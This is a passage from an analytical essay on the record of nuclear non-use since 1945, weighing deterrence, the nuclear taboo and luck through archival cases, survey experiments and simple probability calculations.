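Iran is a different case because it had no nuclear weapons to deter anyone with. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites with conventional weapons, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. The United States went back to war with Iran in February 2026. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Waltz wrote that a state making such a strike must be ready to repeat it or occupy the country, and the return to war fits that warning. The attacks also support Sagan's concern about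 preventive war, although elected leaders ordered them and Sagan expected the pressure to come mainly from generals.

Neither Israel nor the United States used a nuclear weapon against Iran, although Iran could not have retaliated with one. Conventional bombs could achieve much of what the attackers wanted, so this is weak evidence for any kind of nuclear restraint. Trump's refusal to use a nuclear weapon even against Pickaxe Mountain, which conventional bombs may not reach, is stronger evidence.

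### How far the confidence extends

If deterrence explains the record, the record is a reason for confidence only where the four conditions hold. A simple model shows how little eighty-one years can say about the rest. Suppose that the conditions hold 99% of the time, with a risk of nuclear use of 0.01% a year, and fail 1% of the time, with a risk of 10% a year. The average is about 0.11% a year:

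0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.11%

About nine-tenths of the average risk comes from the 1% of the time when deterrence is not working. Eighty-one years would include less than ten months of such time, so the unbroken record is hardly any evidence that a 10% annual risk during those periods is too high an estimate. If the conditions for deterrence began to fail 5% of the time, the average risk would rise to about 0.5% a year, and the past record would not reflect the change.

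Arms control can help to keep the conditions in place, because limits and inspections make it harder for either side to believe that the other is preparing a disarming strike, but little of it is left. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing New START's main limits after the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). By August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

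Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence all three countries had endorsed in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. But their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports.

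Waltz would not worry much about the lost limits, because he thought a few surviving warheads deter as well as thousands. That is probably right about deliberate attack by a government that feels secure. It is less reassuring about a leader who faces defeat or overthrow, or who believes a false warning. Waltz expected other states to avoid pushing a nuclear power that far. The safety of deterrence therefore depends on the judgment of a country's enemies as well as its own leaders. In the Ukraine war, Russia's enemies have so far been careful about NATO's role while striking ever deeper into Russia.

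## The nuclear taboo and the tradition of non-use

Deterrence does not explain well why nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. The usual explanation for this restraint is that a shared rule against nuclear use has developed since 1945. Scholars disagree about what kind of rule it is, which matters because some kinds weaken more easily under pressure.

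### Three accounts of the rule

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use would be wrong, not the record of non-use itself. Its core moral principles, that people should not kill non-combatants or cause excessive destruction, are older than the bomb.

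Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, thinks it far-fetched to attribute non-use mainly to a taboo. Taboos forbid people even to discuss breaking them, whereas nuclear states write plans for using the weapons and have considered using them in many crises. Paul instead calls non-use a tradition. Everyone knows how horrific a nuclear attack would be, so a state that made one would badly damage its reputation. Leaders who foresee this deter themselves, and their repeated restraint becomes a tradition. The tradition explains only part of the record, and leaders could abandon it under enough pressure.

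The economist Thomas Schelling explained non-use as a convention. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons is conspicuous, and no further limit is. Two enemies can settle on "no nuclear weapons" without discussing it, but they would struggle to settle on "a few small ones, only at sea". Even a tiny bomb that killed nobody would therefore cross the line. This account doesn't require anyone to think that nuclear use is immoral. Tannenwald rightly objects that people had to draw the line, but once everyone sees it, it can work as Schelling described.

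The three accounts predict different behaviour:

| | Taboo | Tradition | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why leaders hold back | Use would be wrong | Use would ruin their standing | Nobody would know where to stop |
| A use that nobody could trace | Still forbidden | Tempting | Tempting |
| A tiny weapon against troops in a desert | Still forbidden | Less costly than bombing a city | As clear a breach as bombing a city |
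| A large military advantage | Should change little | Could outweigh the cost | Could outweigh the risk of escalation |
| What officials say in private | "Unthinkable", or nothing at all | "The world would condemn us" | "It would set a precedent" |

Officials have several motives at once, and their silence is hard to interpret. If nobody in a meeting mentions nuclear weapons, the officials there may find the idea unthinkable or may have no use for the weapons. The most informative cases are the ones where officials wanted to use nuclear weapons and something stopped them.

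### Korea

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, looks for such cases in American documents, memoirs and interviews. When Chinese troops entered the Korean War in November 1950 and threatened American forces with disaster, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave mainly military reasons against using atomic bombs: the United States had few of them and might need them in Europe, Korea offered few good targets, and using the bomb without deciding the battle would weaken its power to deter. State Department officials worried more about reputation. One warned that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When President Truman let slip at a press conference that its use was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

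Truman's own objection was at least partly moral. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Such recollections tend to be self-flattering, but there is better evidence from 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, when no tradition of non-use existed. Truman halted further atomic bombing that day and told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Despite his objection, General Matthew Ridgway, the new commander in Korea, received authority in April 1951 to use atomic weapons if a major air attack came from outside the country.

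Attitudes toward the bomb may have influenced the military reasons for not using it. Officers tended to find suitable targets only if they favoured the bomb. A research group from Johns Hopkins University reported in March 1951 that there were many large targets but that almost no troops had trained for nuclear battle. Tannenwald attributes the lack of training partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. That is plausible, though a small arsenal would also have left little to train with.

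President Eisenhower had no such reluctance. By 1953 the United States had 1,187 nuclear weapons, up from about 250 in 1949. The National Security Council discussed using them in Korea seven times that spring. On 31 March Eisenhower agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb".

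This is the best evidence that the rule constrained anyone, because both men resented it and were speaking in private. But they feared how others would react, as Paul's account predicts, and neither thought that using the bomb was wrong. The constraint was also too weak to rely on. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons the following year if peace talks failed, and China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo gained time, and accepts that the outcome was partly due to China's decision.

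### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons, though it had plenty of warheads and targets. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered very little. Documents from the time partly contradict this. In October 1964 George Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, wrote that the Soviet Union probably could not "sit by" if the United States used nuclear weapons against China.

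*Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) describes others who thought the risk was worth running. The Joint Chiefs argued in 1964 that nuclear attacks were far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese offensive. In February 1965 Eisenhower, by then retired, advised Johnson that if China entered the war, he should use nuclear weapons if necessary and not feel bound by any "gentleman's agreement" against it.

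Ball also objected that people would accuse the United States of using nuclear weapons only against non-white peoples. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave moral as well as military reasons. In later life he repeatedly said that he had privately advised both presidents never to use the weapons first. In 1997 he denied that world opinion had played any part, which Tannenwald finds implausible. Records from the time still suggest a real aversion. In September 1967 a White House memo listed seven ways to speed up the war, the last of which was to create a wasteland in North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, and called it "virtually unthinkable". Paul could reply that the memo still included it as an option.

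Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, came close to testing Schelling's line. In 1965 he described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would drive metal projectiles at the enemy, so that only conventional effects would reach the target. The planners opposed all of them, even a version in which the explosion took place in the United States. Civilian deaths and radiation on the battlefield cannot explain their opposition, so they were objecting to the use of a nuclear explosion itself.

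Early in 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut the group down because they feared the press would find out.

President Nixon is the clearest case of reputational restraint. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald herself sees little reason to think that Nixon would have refrained if he could have used small nuclear weapons secretly. The case therefore supports Paul on the table's test of an untraceable use, although the protesters opposed the war in general and did not know about the nuclear option.

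### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, while American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand. The desert also suited small nuclear weapons, because they could be used against troops far from any city. Military planners studied some nuclear options, mostly for responding to Iraqi chemical attacks, but senior officials barely discussed them. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that the United States would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, though his officials publicly hinted that it might.

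Some of the recorded reasons for non-use concern identity more than consequences. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". Other officials gave reputational reasons, such as the danger of breaking up the coalition against Iraq.

The 1991 Gulf War was an easy test of the taboo, because the coalition could win with conventional weapons and did so quickly. Tannenwald answers that armies had developed good conventional alternatives partly because nuclear weapons had become unacceptable. This has some merit, but if the lack of a military need also counts as a result of the taboo, almost no case could count against the theory.

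The documents support the view that leaders faced a real constraint, which worked mostly through concern for reputation. Some leaders also had sincere moral objections to using nuclear weapons, while others had none. The documents all come from the United States, which may be an easy case for norms because it is a democracy open to public pressure, as Tannenwald acknowledges. Trump's refusal to use a nuclear weapon against Iran in 2026 fits all three accounts, and historians will need the private records to tell which one explains it.

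### What people say in surveys

If public horror restrains leaders, surveys should detect it. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the expected civilian deaths were the same. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, but just over half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

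When the weapons were equally likely to destroy the target, only 19% of people chose the nuclear option. If people had seen no difference between the weapons, they would have split about evenly, so most did have an aversion to nuclear weapons. For many of them, however, a better chance of destroying the target outweighed that aversion. When experimenters hold deaths and effectiveness constant, people still rank nuclear weapons last, below chemical and biological ones.

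Sagan and Valentino's 2017 study gave respondents a hypothetical choice like Truman's in 1945. Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the advance stalls. The president can fight on to Tehran and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad and kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the bomb. When the bomb would kill 2 million civilians, 48% still preferred it, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president chose it. Of those who supported the strike, 84% held Iran's leaders morally responsible, according to Washington Monthly.

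A third version kept the 100,000 deaths but replaced the nuclear bomb with conventional bombing, and about two-thirds of respondents preferred that to fighting on. The difference of about 11 percentage points roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" mattered. By this measure, the public has some aversion to nuclear weapons, but that aversion would rarely decide its choice when it wants to save its soldiers.

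Later studies have found a similar pattern in Britain, France and Israel, where support for nuclear use rises when nuclear weapons work better than the alternatives and falls when they kill more civilians. Smetana and Onderco (2023) asked Russians about a hypothetical war with NATO and found considerable aversion to nuclear use. That is mildly reassuring, although the Russian public has little power to stop its president.

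The answers also change with the wording. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iran experiment with added questions about ethics and law, and found that norms against attacking civilians did reduce support. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a campaign group's summary of another study, reports that vivid information about the harm also reduces support. The study's researchers concluded that the taboo, "if it exists, is fragile".

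Schwartz (2024) studied the foreign reactions on which Paul's account depends. NSC-68, an influential American policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would rally behind their own government's use of nuclear weapons but that many more people abroad would doubt it was just. Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, varied which country carried out the attack. People supported nuclear use by an ally or partner no less than use by their own government, and between 37% and 54% supported it even when a foreign country attacked. If these results are right, a government that used nuclear weapons might lose less standing among its friends than Dulles feared. But none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no reason to fear retaliation.

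### Whether surveys tell us anything about leaders

Critics object that answering a questionnaire is very different from ordering an attack. A respondent has a few minutes, no advisers and no responsibility for the result. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) argue that the invented scenarios leave out real political stakes, and based their own experiment on Trump's statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 campaign. Washington Monthly points out that the fictional Joint Chiefs in the Iran study gave no opinion. In a real crisis, generals, former officials and allied governments would probably speak out, and many voters would listen.

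These are good reasons not to treat 56% support as a 56% chance that a president would use the bomb. But the experiments test the narrower claim that public opinion would stop a president who wanted to use it. The archival evidence for the norm depends heavily on that claim, because Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon held back largely for fear of what the public would think. It is inconsistent to cite the public's horror from the archives while dismissing surveys of public opinion. However, these leaders were restrained by the reaction they expected, and a president who expects outrage may hold back even if the surveys are right and most voters would approve.

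Evidence about decision-makers themselves is thinner. Pauly (2018) studied Cold War wargames and found that the American officials and officers who played them worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. By contrast, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) warns against assuming that leaders will avoid nuclear use in a deep crisis. In its online experiments, which began in 2019 and used variations of the Iran scenario, preferences depended heavily on context and personality. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of this research, calls the evidence impressive but contested. Participants in both wargames and experiments know that nobody will die, so neither kind of evidence comes very close to the real decision.

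### How each quiet year could lower the risk

If a norm is part of the explanation, past non-use may help cause future non-use. Tannenwald describes one way this happens. Leaders at first avoid the weapons for various reasons, including deterrence, a shortage of bombs or chance. After enough repetitions, people come to expect restraint and eventually regard it as an obligation. Non-use can therefore strengthen the norm even when it was due to luck.

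President Johnson appealed to the precedent of non-use as early as September 1964, when he said, "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another." A leader who used a nuclear weapon now would break a precedent more than four times as long.

Restraint also leads governments to build forces and sign agreements that would make later nuclear use harder to justify. The Kennedy administration invested in conventional forces to have other options, which made nuclear weapons less necessary in the next crisis. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons when it joined the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America.

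The norm can also weaken even if no one uses nuclear weapons. MacDonald (2022), in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, argues that nuclear threats and small battlefield weapons that look more usable both weaken the norm. Paul worried in 2010 that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the circumstances in which they might use nuclear weapons. Non-use also sets a stronger precedent when a government losing a war refuses to use its nuclear weapons than when no government has a reason to use them.

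### What a norm does to the arithmetic

Under Laplace's rule, a year without nuclear use lowers only the estimate of the risk. If each such year also strengthens the norm against use, it lowers the risk itself, so the years are no longer independent trials.

Suppose the chance of use was 2% in the first year after the war, and each quiet year made the next year's chance 3% smaller than it had been. After n quiet years, the chance for the following year is

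2% × 0.97^n

If the norm has strengthened at this rate, the annual risk after eighty-one years is about 0.17%. The chance of getting through all those years without nuclear use was 54%, the same as with a constant risk of 0.75% a year. The chance of use over the next century is about 5% if the norm continues to strengthen at this rate, but 53% if the risk is constant. The record of non-use is equally consistent with both, so the case for the lower figure depends on other evidence that the norm is still growing. The archives suggest that it grew from 1945 to 1991, but the surveys and recent nuclear threats make it doubtful that it has grown at a steady rate since.

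A norm also makes the risk after a first use very different from the risk before it. Under Laplace's rule, a nuclear attack next year would only double the annual estimate, from 1.2% to 2/84, or 2.4%. In the example with the norm, if one use destroyed the accumulated restraint and returned the risk to its starting level, the annual chance would rise about twelvefold, from 0.17% to 2%.

If the next use of a nuclear weapon made later uses more likely, that would affect forecasts of total harm more than forecasts of the next use itself. Suppose the risk is 0.5% a year until someone uses a weapon and 5% a year afterwards. The chance of at least one use in a century is 39%, the same as if the risk stayed at 0.5%, but the expected number of years with nuclear use rises from 0.5 to about 1.5.

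Schelling thought that another use of nuclear weapons could either renew the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the norm, or show that the weapons work and make them ordinary. There is a little historical evidence for both. The second atomic bomb followed the first by three days, which suggests that one use can make another easier. Poison gas suggests the opposite, since armies used it widely in the First World War but hardly at all on the battlefields of the Second. Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran in the 1980s and Syria's on its own people also did not make chemical weapons normal for everyone else.

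Much would depend on whether the attacker gained from the attack and how other governments responded. A small strike that won a war easily and drew little punishment would set a dangerous precedent. To restore the norm, governments would have to punish the attacker without provoking further nuclear use, and MacDonald warns that they would have to improvise.

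## Whether non-use was luck

Deterrence and the norm against use explain why leaders decided not to use nuclear weapons, but they explain less about false alarms and submarines out of radio contact, where the outcome depended on people and machines that no leader was directing. Several people who held high office in the Cold War thought luck was also part of the explanation. In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sherwin (2020) recalls that Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised President Kennedy in 1962, put the peaceful end of the crisis down to "plain dumb luck". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the world had avoided war "because we lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides". General George Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, credited a mixture of skill, luck and divine intervention.

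Hatfield's *Luck in War* contrasts McNamara's remark with one by a later defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who said that the Cold War "wasn't won through fate or luck". The two remarks don't quite contradict each other, because Rumsfeld was explaining how the Cold War was won and McNamara how nuclear war was avoided. McNamara himself argued against luck's role in the crisis until later in life, according to *What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025). Participants are good witnesses to what they failed to control, but they can't learn from living through one crisis how often such crises end badly.

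### Three meanings of luck

People who call an outcome lucky may mean that it was unlikely beforehand, that nobody controlled it, or that a small change in the circumstances would have changed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* collects cases that fit some of these meanings but not others. The table applies all three meanings to some of these cases.

| Case | Unlikely beforehand? | Outside the person's control? | Could easily have gone otherwise? |
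|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wins a lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sun rises | No | Yes | No |
| Someone survives one round of Russian roulette | No, the chance was 5 in 6 | Yes | Yes |
| One of a billion bounty hunters kills a skilled fugitive by a fluke | No, with so many attempts | Yes | No |
| A worker blows up a building as planned, though a mouse had cut the wiring and the current came back by accident | Yes | Arguably not | Yes |

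No one controls the sunrise, yet it is certain. False alarms of nuclear attack could be similar. If the officers who receive them nearly always disbelieve them, the result is very likely to be good even though the president has no control over it. The fugitive's case is less comforting, because tiny risks add up over many occasions.

If Kennedy was right that the chance of war in the Cuban crisis was one in three, peace was twice as likely as war. Peace was therefore not lucky in the sense of being improbable, but most people would still call it lucky, just as they would call someone lucky to survive Russian roulette. The philosopher Neil Levy's explanation is that when more is at stake, a smaller chance of disaster is enough for people to call an escape lucky. E. J. Coffman objects that every airline passenger would then be lucky to land safely.

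Nicholas Rescher builds the stakes into a formula, in which S is how much the outcome matters and P is how probable it was:

luck = S × (1 − P)

By this measure, escaping a 1% chance of nuclear war is as lucky as winning a coin toss with a fiftieth as much at stake. People may use the word "lucky" this way, but if so, it is a poor guide to probability. Someone who says the world was lucky in 1962 might put the chance of war at 50% or at 1%.

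### Pelopidas on the limits of control

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, has done most to make luck a subject of nuclear scholarship. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he defines nuclear luck as avoiding an unwanted nuclear explosion for reasons other than the control practices meant to prevent one, or because those practices failed. One example occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system showed American missiles on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to tell his superiors, but he assumed the system had malfunctioned and did not. In Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019), Krepon stresses that Petrov "did not go by the book". By Pelopidas's definition this was luck, even if Petrov's experience made his decision likely.

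A narrower definition of nuclear luck is more useful for estimating risk. It includes only the part of the good outcome that was neither controlled nor highly probable in advance. Petrov's decision counts as luck only to the extent that another officer might well have acted differently.

Pelopidas's main complaint is that scholars and officials overrate control. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas 2017) disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution, and traces how the French came to interpret the Cuban crisis. France is a particularly acute case of overconfidence. Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland also criticize Thomas Schelling, who described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a leader lets a crisis slip partly out of control so that the other side backs down first. They argue that Schelling treated this danger as something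 a leader could adjust, and was too quick to dismiss what nobody can predict or control. Kalanyos recounts that Schelling called colleagues who worried about how the Cuban crisis had ended "a bunch of nervous nellies".

This argument has considerable merit. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott, who study the psychology of brinkmanship, accept that leaders can use chance to gain leverage. But leaders may overreact to an accident, lose their tempers when humiliated, or have to respond to something a subordinate has already done, so a leader who raises the risk on purpose cannot know by how much.

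However, the argument about control does not establish that the risk was high. Kalanyos holds that luck is by nature impossible to calculate, and criticises an earlier writer, Alan Phillips, for trying. If that is right, nobody has grounds for saying that nuclear war was likely. The objection to confidence still stands, because a government that cannot calculate a danger has no grounds for calling it small. Scott Sagan, whose book *The Limits of Safety* is one of the main sources on nuclear accidents, named luck as a factor in the Cuban crisis but did not want to overstate it, because many other factors had shaped the outcome.

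### What Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled in 1962

Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He ordered a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would remove the missiles.

Much of this was deliberate. As Sherwin tells it, neither leader wanted a war, and Kennedy rejected the Joint Chiefs' recommendation to attack Cuba. His military advisers kept pressing for a full-scale invasion, according to Chatham House. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, persuaded him that diplomacy could work. Fidel Castro also helped, by sending a message that frightened Khrushchev into thinking an American attack was about to begin. Castro controlled that message, but Kennedy and Khrushchev did not, so whether it counts as luck depends on whose luck is meant.

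Other things were outside both leaders' control, and Kennedy did not know about some of them. Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October, twelve days before he heard about the missiles, and stayed until 1 December. American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). They included warheads for tactical weapons, which Soviet troops could have used against an invasion force. Kennedy decided not to invade, but he did not know about these warheads, which were one of the best reasons not to. A president who weighed the same information slightly differently could have unknowingly sent troops against nuclear weapons.

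That would not have made nuclear use certain. Nikolai Beloborodov, the Soviet officer in charge of the warheads, said of using the tactical weapons that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war". His view is reassuring, but other people's decisions would also have mattered, and he was not under fire when he said it.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy used small depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, not knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. The National Security Archive (2012), drawing on Soviet and American documents, describes how the submarines' crews were coping with extreme heat and failing equipment. The most famous encounter, with the submarine B-59, took place on 27 October, the day Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that on 31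 October the navy forced up another submarine with a nuclear torpedo aboard, the third to surface during the crisis.

What happened on B-59 is still disputed. In the version that Krepon retells, three officers had agreed to fire their nuclear torpedo only if all were in favour, and two voted to fire but the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Arkhipov gave his own account at a conference in Moscow in 1997. The National Security Archive says only that this account "implicitly confirms" that the captain could have used the torpedo, which makes it good evidence of real danger but much weaker evidence of a formal vote. If two of the three officers did vote to fire, a different third officer might well have meant nuclear use, but if the captain briefly thought he was under attack and then calmed down, the chance may have been a few per cent.

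Historians have moved towards a darker view of the Cuban missile crisis. Recent overviews treat it as a near-catastrophe and its outcome as lucky, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. *Facing Nuclear War* (Lebow and Pelopidas, 2023) uses counterfactuals, asking what would have followed if particular events had gone differently, and concludes that the risk of runaway escalation was higher than most people assume. Counterfactuals are better at finding overlooked routes to war than at showing how likely each one was, because that depends on what people would have done next in a situation that never arose.

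Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance of an invasion that met nuclear fire, a 5% chance that a submarine would use its torpedo, and a 5% chance of use by any other route. If these were independent, the chance of nuclear use was

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 19%

On these figures the crisis was terrifying, and the good outcome still had a chance of 81%.

### Calculating how lucky the record could be

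The claim that eighty-one years of non-use was improbable luck is easier to check than the claim about one crisis, because the luck would have had to last. Suppose someone in 1945 gave equal weight to three possible annual rates of nuclear use. Each rate's weight now is its original weight multiplied by the probability of eighty-one years of non-use at that rate, rescaled so that the three weights add up to 100%.

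| Annual rate | Weight in 1945 | Chance of 81 quiet years | Product | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 92.2% | 30.7% | 66% |
| 1% | 33.3% | 44.3% | 14.8% | 32% |
| 4% | 33.3% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 3% |

Eighty years of non-use lower the average estimated rate of nuclear use from 1.7% a year to about 0.5%. Of the rates considered, only 4% a year would make non-use a fluke, with a chance of about 1 in 27, and that rate is now much less probable than before. In general, the less likely non-use was under a hypothesis, the more the record counts against that hypothesis.

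Milder luck is much harder to exclude. At a rate of 0.85% a year, there was an even chance of eighty-one years without nuclear use. At any higher rate, the record was less likely than not. Someone who believes the rate is 1% can therefore say that the world was slightly lucky, and still has about a one-in-three chance of being right.

The result also depends on where people start:

| Weights in 1945 on 0.1%, 1% and 4% | Average rate then | Weights now | Average rate now |
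|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.7% | 66%, 32%, 3% | 0.5% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 2.7% | 37%, 54%, 9% | 0.9% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 3.7% | 46%, 22%, 33% | 1.6% |

Even someone who was 90% sure of the highest rate in 1945 should now think it less likely than not. To give it even odds today, they would have had to start about 95% sure, with the rest split equally between the lower rates, and nobody had grounds for such certainty then. Evidence from inside the crises could still make the highest rate as likely as not, by showing that the world came close to nuclear use more often than we would expect if the rate were low.

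### Close calls that add up to too much

The podcast host Julia Galef raised a problem with that evidence when interviewing the philosopher Toby Ord in Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021). Galef would have given many of the near misses, taken one at a time, about a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. Together, such estimates make it "really surprising" that no war happened, which made Galef doubt them. Ord agreed that totals so large suggest something has gone wrong. He added that it is extremely difficult to assign probabilities to events whose outcome we already know, and that very little has been written about how to do it.

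The arithmetic supports Galef. If there were ten near misses and each had a 25% chance of leading to war, the chance that none would do so was 0.75^10, or 5.6%. With twenty near misses, it was 0.3%. If each had a 2.5% chance instead, the chance of avoiding war all ten times was 78%, about 14 times as high as under the 25% view. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the 25% view a probability of about 7%.

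This is a reason to lower the estimates as a group, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. A single crisis is less than 1.5 times as likely to end without war if the risk is one in thirty as it is if the risk is one in three. Kennedy's guess could therefore be right even if most of the other incidents were much safer than they look. If the Cuban crisis had a one-in-three chance of war and nine other incidents had a 2% chance each, the chance of getting through all ten without war was 56%, which would not have required extraordinary luck.

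Individual estimates might be too high because a story about a near miss usually ends at the last safeguard that worked and leaves out the others behind it. Krepon's example is the bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. By his account, five of the six safety devices on one of its hydrogen bombs failed. How close this came to disaster depends on how likely the sixth device was to fail in the same crash, and the failure of the other five doesn't settle that. It does make it hard to believe that the devices failed independently and rarely, as their designers presumably hoped.

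Some close calls may also be known only to a few governments. Some states release far fewer documents than the United States, and even in American archives the incidents are hard to find. Discovering more close calls would make the past look more dangerous, but it would also lower the estimated chance that any one of them would end in nuclear use, because the world would have come through more of them.

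### Incompetence, or a hidden safeguard

A longer version of the same disagreement took place on the forum LessWrong, where *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020) described two camps. One looks at the near misses and concludes that humanity can't be trusted with very dangerous technology. The other observes that there has been no use and no accidental detonation since 1945, the best possible outcome, and takes that as evidence of competence. The participants cared about the answer partly because it affected how worried they were about AI.

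Buck is a pessimist but admits that pessimism loses "Bayes points", the credit a view earns for having given a high probability to what then happened. A pessimist should have expected at least one more bomb to go off. Rohin Shah, on the other side, argued that the lack of terrible failures implies some "filter" that makes them unlikely, even if nobody can identify it. Another participant, Vaniver, compared the question to poker. Calling someone good at poker means that something about them caused their past wins and makes future wins likely, whereas someone who won last week by chance was merely lucky. An observer sees only the wins and has to infer whether skill caused them.

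Shah's inference is sound, and is the same step as shifting probability from a 4% annual risk to a 0.1% annual risk, but nobody can check whether an unidentified filter is still working. Shah accepted that the filter could be weaker than it looked, and said that evidence of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 would be a substantial reason to think so. Vaniver worried that catastrophes would be undercounted because the people who died in them are not around to count them. Shah thought this effect was small for disasters that would leave most people alive.

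Both camps can be right about the evidence they cite, and one can put the two kinds together in a single calculation. Suppose that, if governments are careless with nuclear weapons, there was a 90% chance of many serious near misses and a 30% chance that all of them would end well. If governments are careful, suppose that many near misses had only a 30% chance, but that if they happened there was a 90% chance that all would end well. The chance of what we have seen, many near misses and no use, is then

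careless: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

careful: 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%

With these invented figures, the two kinds of evidence cancel exactly, so someone who began at even odds should stay there. The good outcomes alone would favour carefulness by three to one, and the near misses alone would favour carelessness by the same ratio. Real figures would not balance exactly, but anyone who cites only one kind of evidence should expect the other to shift their estimate in the opposite direction.

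### Past luck and present risk

Saying that the world was lucky makes a claim about how probable non-use was beforehand. To support that claim, we need evidence beyond the good outcome about what people were about to do, how many safeguards were left, and what the leaders did not know.

Past luck also doesn't determine today's risk. If the annual risk of use was 3% for the eighteen years up to August 1963 and has been 0.2% since, the chance of non-use over the whole period was only about 51%, yet today's risk is low. If the annual risk was instead 0.1% until 2021 and has been 2% in the five years since, the chance of non-use was 84%, so it took little luck, but today's risk is ten times as high as in the first case.

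Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link the year after the Cuban missile crisis, one sign that the fright of 1962 made the world safer. Kalanyos suggests that leaders who have experienced nuclear luck may become less confident and more averse to risk. This works only if they recognise it as luck, and Pelopidas worries that officials who remember the crisis as a triumph of management will take the same chances again. The last member of the governing elite who had witnessed the crisis had died by 2017. Wheeler and Williams, in *Surviving the Unmanageable*, argue that Cold War methods of crisis management have become more fragile anyway, now that there are more nuclear rivals and technology is changing quickly. Kennedy and Khrushchev had thirteen days between the discovery of the missiles and the announcement of their withdrawal, and leaders in a future crisis may have much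 less time to correct a mistake.

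## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

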